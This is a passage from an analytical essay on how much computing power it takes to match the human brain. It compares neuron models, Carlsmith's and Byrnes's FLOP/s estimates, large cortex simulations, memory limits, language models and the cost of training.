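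A model without calcium spikes would miss this mechanism, but two compartments seem to be enough to include it. In *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness*, each layer 5 neuron has one compartment for the cell body and one for the upper dendrites. Input from the thalamus allows spikes from the cell body to set off calcium spikes and bursts. The model reproduced the main features of the whisker experiment, but those results were known before the model was built, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. If each compartment took as much computation as a Hodgkin-Huxley model, the neuron would take 2.4 million FLOP/s, about 8,000 times less than the seven-layer network.

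Even two compartments might be more than the experiment requires. Suppressing the dendrites also makes the whole neuron less likely to fire in bursts, so a point neuron with adjustable sensitivity might produce the same change in detection. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the location or timing of dendritic activity affects behaviour even when the neuron's output stays the same.

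The false alarms suggest that the mice may have felt a movement that didn't happen, and *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* calls this interpretation bold but highly plausible. It is much harder to get evidence about conscious experience than about licking. *Apical amplification* proposes that upper dendrites contribute to conscious perception, but says direct evidence is extremely difficult to obtain because researchers would need to record how different parts of a single neuron affect one another.

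### Which circuits researchers can test

The crab and fly circuits are not a random sample. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marder says she keeps working on a small circuit because she knows exactly what it does and can measure when it fails. Without that knowledge, nobody can tell whether a simpler model has lost something essential.

Unpublished failures also make simple models look more successful than they are. Suppose simple models would work for 50 circuits out of 100, and researchers publish 45 of the successes but only five of the failures. The published success rate would be 90 per cent. Larson suspects a bias of this kind. He points out that simple models may be unable to explain what they haven't explained yet, and he resists generalising from the retina, where they do fairly well, to the rest of the brain.

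Carlsmith takes the concern seriously but offers another explanation. Researchers may have succeeded near the senses and muscles because they can identify and control the inputs and outputs there. Neurons deeper in the cortex could be just as easy to model if researchers had the same access to them. This is plausible, but both explanations could be true, since a job that people can describe in one sentence, such as keeping three muscles in rhythm, probably also takes little computation.

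The evidence can also overstate how much dendrites matter. A laboratory that changes the activity of dendrites and sees no effect on behaviour may be less likely to publish than one that finds an effect. Experiments on dendrites also tend to use tasks in which researchers already expect dendrites to matter.

This selection effect is weaker in the fly experiment with 106 neuron types, because the researchers chose types that they could activate with existing genetic tools and find on the map, whether or not the model predicted any effect. But all of these types come from the brain's main feeding region, so the experiment provides little evidence about other parts of the brain.

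Larson concludes that anyone who wants to simplify a neuron should have to show that the simplification is safe, and that until then we should assume the highest estimates of the computation needed. Carlsmith disagrees with this default. Discussing how the brain learns, he accepts that nobody can rule out a very large requirement, but he doesn't think this makes a large requirement the best guess.

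## What each reading implies for the computing power needed to match the brain

Larson's default and Carlsmith's imply very different amounts of computing power. Carlsmith took five models of how a neuron's input determines when it fires and calculated how much computing power each would need for $10^{11}$ neurons. The highest total is a hundred billion times the lowest.

| Model of each neuron | FLOPs per time step | Time step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
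|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial unit | 1 | 10 ms | $10^{13}$ |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 | 1 ms | about $10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 120 | 0.1 ms | about $10^{17}$ |
| Seven-layer imitating network | $10^7$ | 1 ms | about $10^{21}$ |
| Hay's compartmental model | perhaps $10^{10}$ per ms | not specified | perhaps $10^{24}$ |

The figure for the simple unit allows one FLOP every 10 milliseconds to replace a negative sum with zero. It excludes adding up the inputs because Carlsmith counts synapses separately. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike that arrives at a synapse, or $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The next two rows use Izhikevich's counts and also leave out synapses. The figure for the imitating network already includes them, and is the earlier total of $2 \times 10^{21}$ rounded down.

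The last row is little more than a guess, and Carlsmith puts question marks beside it. He took the computation needed to run the imitating network and multiplied it by about 1,000, based on the network running 2,000 times faster than the compartmental model. That speedup is a ratio of running times, not of FLOPs.

The table dates from 2020, before anyone had found a much smaller copy of the same neuron. The smallest accurate copy needs about 5 million FLOP/s per neuron, which would lower the fourth row to $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

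### Time steps and spikes

Every total in the table assumes that the program updates each neuron at each time step, whether or not anything has happened. Neurons fire only about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, but a program with one-millisecond steps updates them 1,000 times per second. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar appears to have made a much smaller allowance in 2010, according to Carlsmith: one millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model for each spike that a neuron sends. For the whole brain, that comes to

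$$10^{11} \times (0.1 \text{ to } 1) \times 1{,}200 \approx 10^{13} \text{ to } 10^{14} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

instead of $10^{17}$. The same change would reduce the imitating network's total to between $2 \times 10^{17}$ and $2 \times 10^{18}$.

A program might not be able to save this much, because it has to calculate whether a neuron fires to determine whether an update is due. It could update a neuron whenever a spike arrives, since the voltage of an integrate-and-fire neuron follows a known formula between spikes. A neuron with 1,000 synapses that each receive a spike every ten seconds would then need 100 updates per second, a tenth of the number needed with time steps. But a neuron with 10,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second would need 10,000 updates per second, more than with time steps. Christiano suggested to Carlsmith that a program could instead collect the input over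 a longer period, then calculate all the output spikes for that period together.

Shorter time steps require more computation. Some networks of integrate-and-fire neurons synchronise correctly in simulation only with steps of about 0.001 milliseconds, which requires about 1,000 times as many updates as one-millisecond steps. But the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps, and his simulated networks can still recognise numbers and predict sequences.

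Carlsmith guesses that in many contexts, though not all, only the firing rate matters. One piece of evidence is a simulation in which Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman changed a single spike among millions, and the whole network's firing reorganised within half a second. Real brains keep working even though noise constantly shifts their spikes, so they probably don't rely on the exact pattern.

### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

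A large simulation from 2025 gives a better idea of how much computing power compartmental models need. Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Their model had about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and hundreds of compartments in each neuron. GeekWire (2025) reports that one second of brain activity took at most 32 seconds to simulate, on a machine capable of $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s.

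If the program had used all of that capacity, each neuron would have needed about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per second of its own activity. In fact, it used very little. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, put the simulation's estimated performance at about $7 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s. If that rate applies to the run that was 32 times slower than real time, the cost per neuron was

$$\frac{7 \times 10^{15} \times 32}{9 \times 10^{6}} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

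This is about 400 times less than the $10^{13}$ FLOP/s per neuron behind the last row of Carlsmith's table, and close to the $2 \times 10^{10}$ that the seven-layer imitating network takes. For $10^{11}$ neurons, the total would be about $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, so the gap between the last two rows may be much smaller than the table shows.

However, the mouse neurons were simpler than Hay's. The *Publication* page for the Neulite simulator describes them as "perisomatic", meaning that the model puts the voltage-dependent channels around the cell body and treats the dendrites as passive cables. Hay's neuron has 12 types of channel in its dendrites and would probably take several times as much computation, though a factor of 400 would be surprising.

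The run measured only simulation cost, because the simulated cortex didn't perform any task. The simulation left out changes in synaptic strength and the effects of neuromodulators (chemicals that alter how neurons respond), and its sensory input was not very detailed. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that building such a model on a supercomputer "does not mean that such a model is complete or accurate".

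### How Carlsmith and Byrnes reach their totals

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and less than 10 per cent likely that more than $10^{21}$ FLOP/s is required. His plausible estimates run from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP/s. He suspects that the tasks don't require a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron. He warns that he isn't a neuroscientist and that the experts he interviewed may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

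In *Thoughts on Hardware Compute Requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calls $10^{14}$ FLOP/s "a very conservative upper bound". He starts from Carlsmith's budget and chooses lower values.

| Assumption | Carlsmith | Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ | $10^{14}$ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 to 1, probably nearer 0.1 |
| FLOPs per arriving spike | 1 to 100 | 1 |
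| FLOP/s for synapses | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ |
| FLOP/s for firing | $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ | no separate allowance |

Byrnes has good reason to prefer the lower synapse count. He traces the higher count partly to an unexplained figure in a talk by the neuroscientist Henry Markram, and partly to a calculation that gives every neuron as many synapses as a cortical pyramidal neuron. But most neurons are granule cells in the cerebellum, which have far fewer.

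The missing allowance for firing is harder to defend if we read Byrnes's figure as a simulation cost. Divided among $10^{11}$ neurons, $10^{14}$ FLOP/s is one FLOP per neuron per millisecond. Even a basic integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest spiking model available, takes about five FLOPs per update, counting the comparison with the threshold, so a program that updated every neuron each millisecond would exceed his upper bound. The bound holds only if the program can update neurons less often or run the brain's learning algorithms without simulating neurons. Byrnes expects the second, and his unused factor of 100 is a rough allowance for it. Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ FLOP/s allows ten FLOPs per neuron per millisecond, close to the 13 that Izhikevich's model takes.

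Their targets also differ. Carlsmith wants to cover every task the brain can perform, including learning. Byrnes has in mind an AI that matches the mathematician John von Neumann at science, three years after people widely know how to build one. Such an AI wouldn't need a sense of smell, for example.

Byrnes gives a 75 per cent chance that one gaming computer from January 2023 could run such an AI at human speed. Its graphics processor, an Nvidia RTX 4090, performs about $8.3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s. If he is wrong, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that saves the brain an enormous amount of computation, and will make up for it with brute force.

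When Byrnes wrote, 108 forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a much higher median estimate of $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He speculates that they had in mind an easier test that a very large and inefficient language model might pass.

### Memory and data movement

A FLOP count leaves out the work of moving data to where the processor needs them. Carlsmith states that he assumes the data are already there, and adds that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling. The mouse simulation supports this last point, since it used less than 2 per cent of Fugaku's arithmetic capacity.

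Feng and colleagues found something similar with much simpler neurons. They simulated 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, at $2.4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, about 1 per cent of the peak speed of the processors they used. For each arriving spike, the program fetches data from scattered places in memory and then does only a little arithmetic. The messages between processors also average only 357 bytes, while the network needs messages of several thousand bytes to work efficiently. The simulation ran for about 2,900 seconds, but the researchers don't report how many seconds of brain activity it simulated, so we can't compare the computation it required with the figures in the table.

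The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 of the machine's nodes, which together hold about 2.7 million gigabytes, just to fit in memory. In a test on a small part of the brain, the researchers reduced memory use to 22 per cent of the original. Much of the saving came from regenerating synapses when needed instead of storing them, which was possible because the connections were random and never changed. A random number generator could not recreate a real brain's synapses, because they contain what the brain has learned.

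Byrnes thinks the learned information takes up much less space than the synapses. He first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 reads 1,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, so it could read all of it 100 times per second. In 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word, Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes. The RTX 4090 could read that much only ten times per second, even if it had enough memory to hold it.

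If a program does need to store every synapse, memory is a much bigger obstacle than arithmetic. At one byte each, $10^{14}$ synapses take up 100,000 gigabytes. With $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ spikes arriving per second, reading one byte for each spike would take 10 to 100 times the memory bandwidth of the RTX 4090. Yet the same processor can do roughly enough arithmetic by Byrnes's rule of one FLOP per spike. Byrnes lists a mistake about memory among the most likely ways his conclusion could be wrong.

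### Comparison with language models

Present AI gives a rough test of the high figures. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it performs about one multiply-accumulate (two FLOPs) per active parameter. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about $10^{11}$ FLOPs per token, or $10^{13}$ FLOP/s if it writes 100 tokens per second. Long texts need some extra computation.

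The language model uses as much computation as the seven-layer imitating network would need to copy 500 neurons. A honey bee has about a million neurons. If each needed as much computation as the network uses to copy one neuron, the bee's brain would take $2 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s, 2,000 times as much as the language model. This comparison isn't a refutation, because bee neurons are not cortical pyramidal neurons. But language models can write software and solve mathematics problems, and it would be strange if those tasks took so much less computation than the tasks a bee performs.

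If the human brain's algorithms need $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s, they use 200 million times as much computation as the language model. Even if only a thousandth of the brain is used for writing, that part would use 200,000 times as much. Either the brain's method is extremely inefficient by digital standards, or most of the detail in the imitating network contributes nothing to the task.

Byrnes made a similar comparison in 2023 with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, but used his own much lower figure for the brain. He assumed that a tenth of the cortex does roughly the kind of work GPT-3 does, at $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds, which makes $3 \times 10^{12}$ FLOPs per thought. He estimated that one step of GPT-3, including the calculation needed to learn from that step, takes $3 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs, a tenth as much.

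Byrnes's figure for GPT-3 seems too low. The model has 175 billion parameters, so processing one token takes about $3.5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOPs before any learning. With learning, the total is about $10^{12}$, which reduces GPT-3's advantage from tenfold to threefold. Treating one token as one thought is also very approximate. Still, the model and the brain are fairly close on Byrnes's assumptions, but many orders of magnitude apart on the figure for the imitating network.

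If a language model does a task as well as a skilled person, the computation it uses is enough for that task. This is direct evidence about functional cost that doesn't depend on how neurons work, but it covers only the tasks the model can do. The model in this calculation handles text with fixed parameters, whereas a brain also processes sight and sound, controls a body and keeps learning throughout life. In 2023, Byrnes thought people's main advantage over AI was working out how to do things they didn't already know how to do. Abilities like these might take much more computation than writing does.

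A language model also benefits from computation that human brains have already done, because it learns from text in which people have written down their answers, proofs and programs. Recalling a result can take much less computation than finding it for the first time, so the computation a model uses to repeat a known proof is little evidence of how much it took to discover that proof.

### The cost of training

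Training is separate from running the finished system, and for AI it can take far more computation than a single run. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about $10^{10}$ FLOPs to classify one image but took about $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as much.

A brain learns while it works, so the computation needed to train it is its computation per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. Twenty years is about $6.3 \times 10^8$ seconds, so growing up takes $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs at Byrnes's $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, ten times that at Carlsmith's $10^{15}$, and more than $10^{30}$ at the imitating network's $2 \times 10^{21}$. If the estimate of the computation one neuron needs is wrong by some factor, any brain-based estimate of the computation needed to train a human-level AI will be wrong by the same factor.

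Including learning may not change these totals much. Several experts told Carlsmith that learning probably doubles the computation needed to run a fixed network, as it roughly does when an artificial network learns by gradient descent. Some models of synapses with many internal variables might multiply it by up to 30. Neither increase is large compared with the gap between the rows of the table.

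Byrnes points out that brains and AI systems divide their computation between learning and working very differently. Raising an engineer to the age of 20 takes about 20 times as much computation as the engineer's brain uses in one year of work. The AI commentator Holden Karnofsky estimated that the equivalent ratio for AI might be several hundred million. Byrnes has no firm explanation, but he finds it partly convincing that a human-sized brain could usefully learn for millions of years and people die long before then.

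The 20-year figure also leaves out evolution. If the genome encodes a lot of useful knowledge from evolution, an AI without that knowledge might need more than 20 years' worth of computation. Byrnes doubts that this adds much, because he thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce the necessary inborn settings by trial and error.

### How far AI could outdo the brain

Even if the highest figures are right, the computing power needed to copy neurons doesn't support the conclusion that the brain is so powerful that digital AI can hardly hope to match it. Nor does it support the opposite conclusion, that the brain wastes a huge amount of computation and better algorithms could easily beat it.

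Let $S$ be the cost of simulating the brain in detail, $B$ the cost of running its algorithms as efficiently as a computer can, and $M$ the lowest possible cost of doing the brain's job by any method. A full simulation also runs the brain's algorithms, and those algorithms do the job, so

$$M \le B \le S$$

The ratio $B/M$ is how many times more computation the brain's algorithms use than the most efficient algorithms that could do the same job. Suppose $S$ is $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s. If $B$ and $M$ are both $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, the simulation uses 2 million times more computation than the brain's algorithms, but no algorithm could do the same job with less computation than the brain's. If $B$ is $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP/s and $M$ is $10^{13}$ FLOP/s, the simulation uses no more computation than the brain's algorithms, but a better algorithm could do the same job with 200 million times less.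 Measuring $S$ more accurately would not help us choose between these cases, because $S$ is the same in both.

A low value of $B$ would be more informative than a high one. If we knew that the brain's algorithms could run on $10^{14}$ FLOP/s, we would know that human-level AI needs no more than that. An AI system that used $10^{18}$ FLOP/s to do the same job would then have room for at least a 10,000-fold improvement in efficiency. If $B$ were $10^{21}$, we couldn't infer this from the brain, though a much better algorithm might still exist.

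Byrnes describes two common views about $B/M$. Some people expect AI to use far less computation than the brain, because natural selection did not favor skill at programming or inventing technology. Others expect AI to need more for a long time, because the brain is full of finely tuned, evolved machinery that engineers will struggle to reproduce. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and has limited sympathy for the first. When people propose a new design for intelligence, he usually thinks either that the brain already works that way or that the brain's way is better.

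The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds an extreme version of the first view. He has said that a superintelligence could probably design a human-level AI to run on a 286, a computer chip from 1982. He wouldn't be surprised if humans could, at best, write one that runs on a home computer from 1995. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. One objection to the first is that a 286 would be too slow to do even a few operations on every pixel of a live video. Byrnes also doubts that the chip's 16 megabytes of addressable memory could hold enough knowledge about the world.

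Byrnes expects some savings. Leaving out functions such as smell might halve the computation. He is less sure how much changes when an algorithm moves from neurons to silicon, because each material makes some operations easy and others hard. He believes, for example, that the whole cerebellum exists to compensate for how slowly neurons pass signals. If he is right, a computer with much faster signals could leave out the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons.
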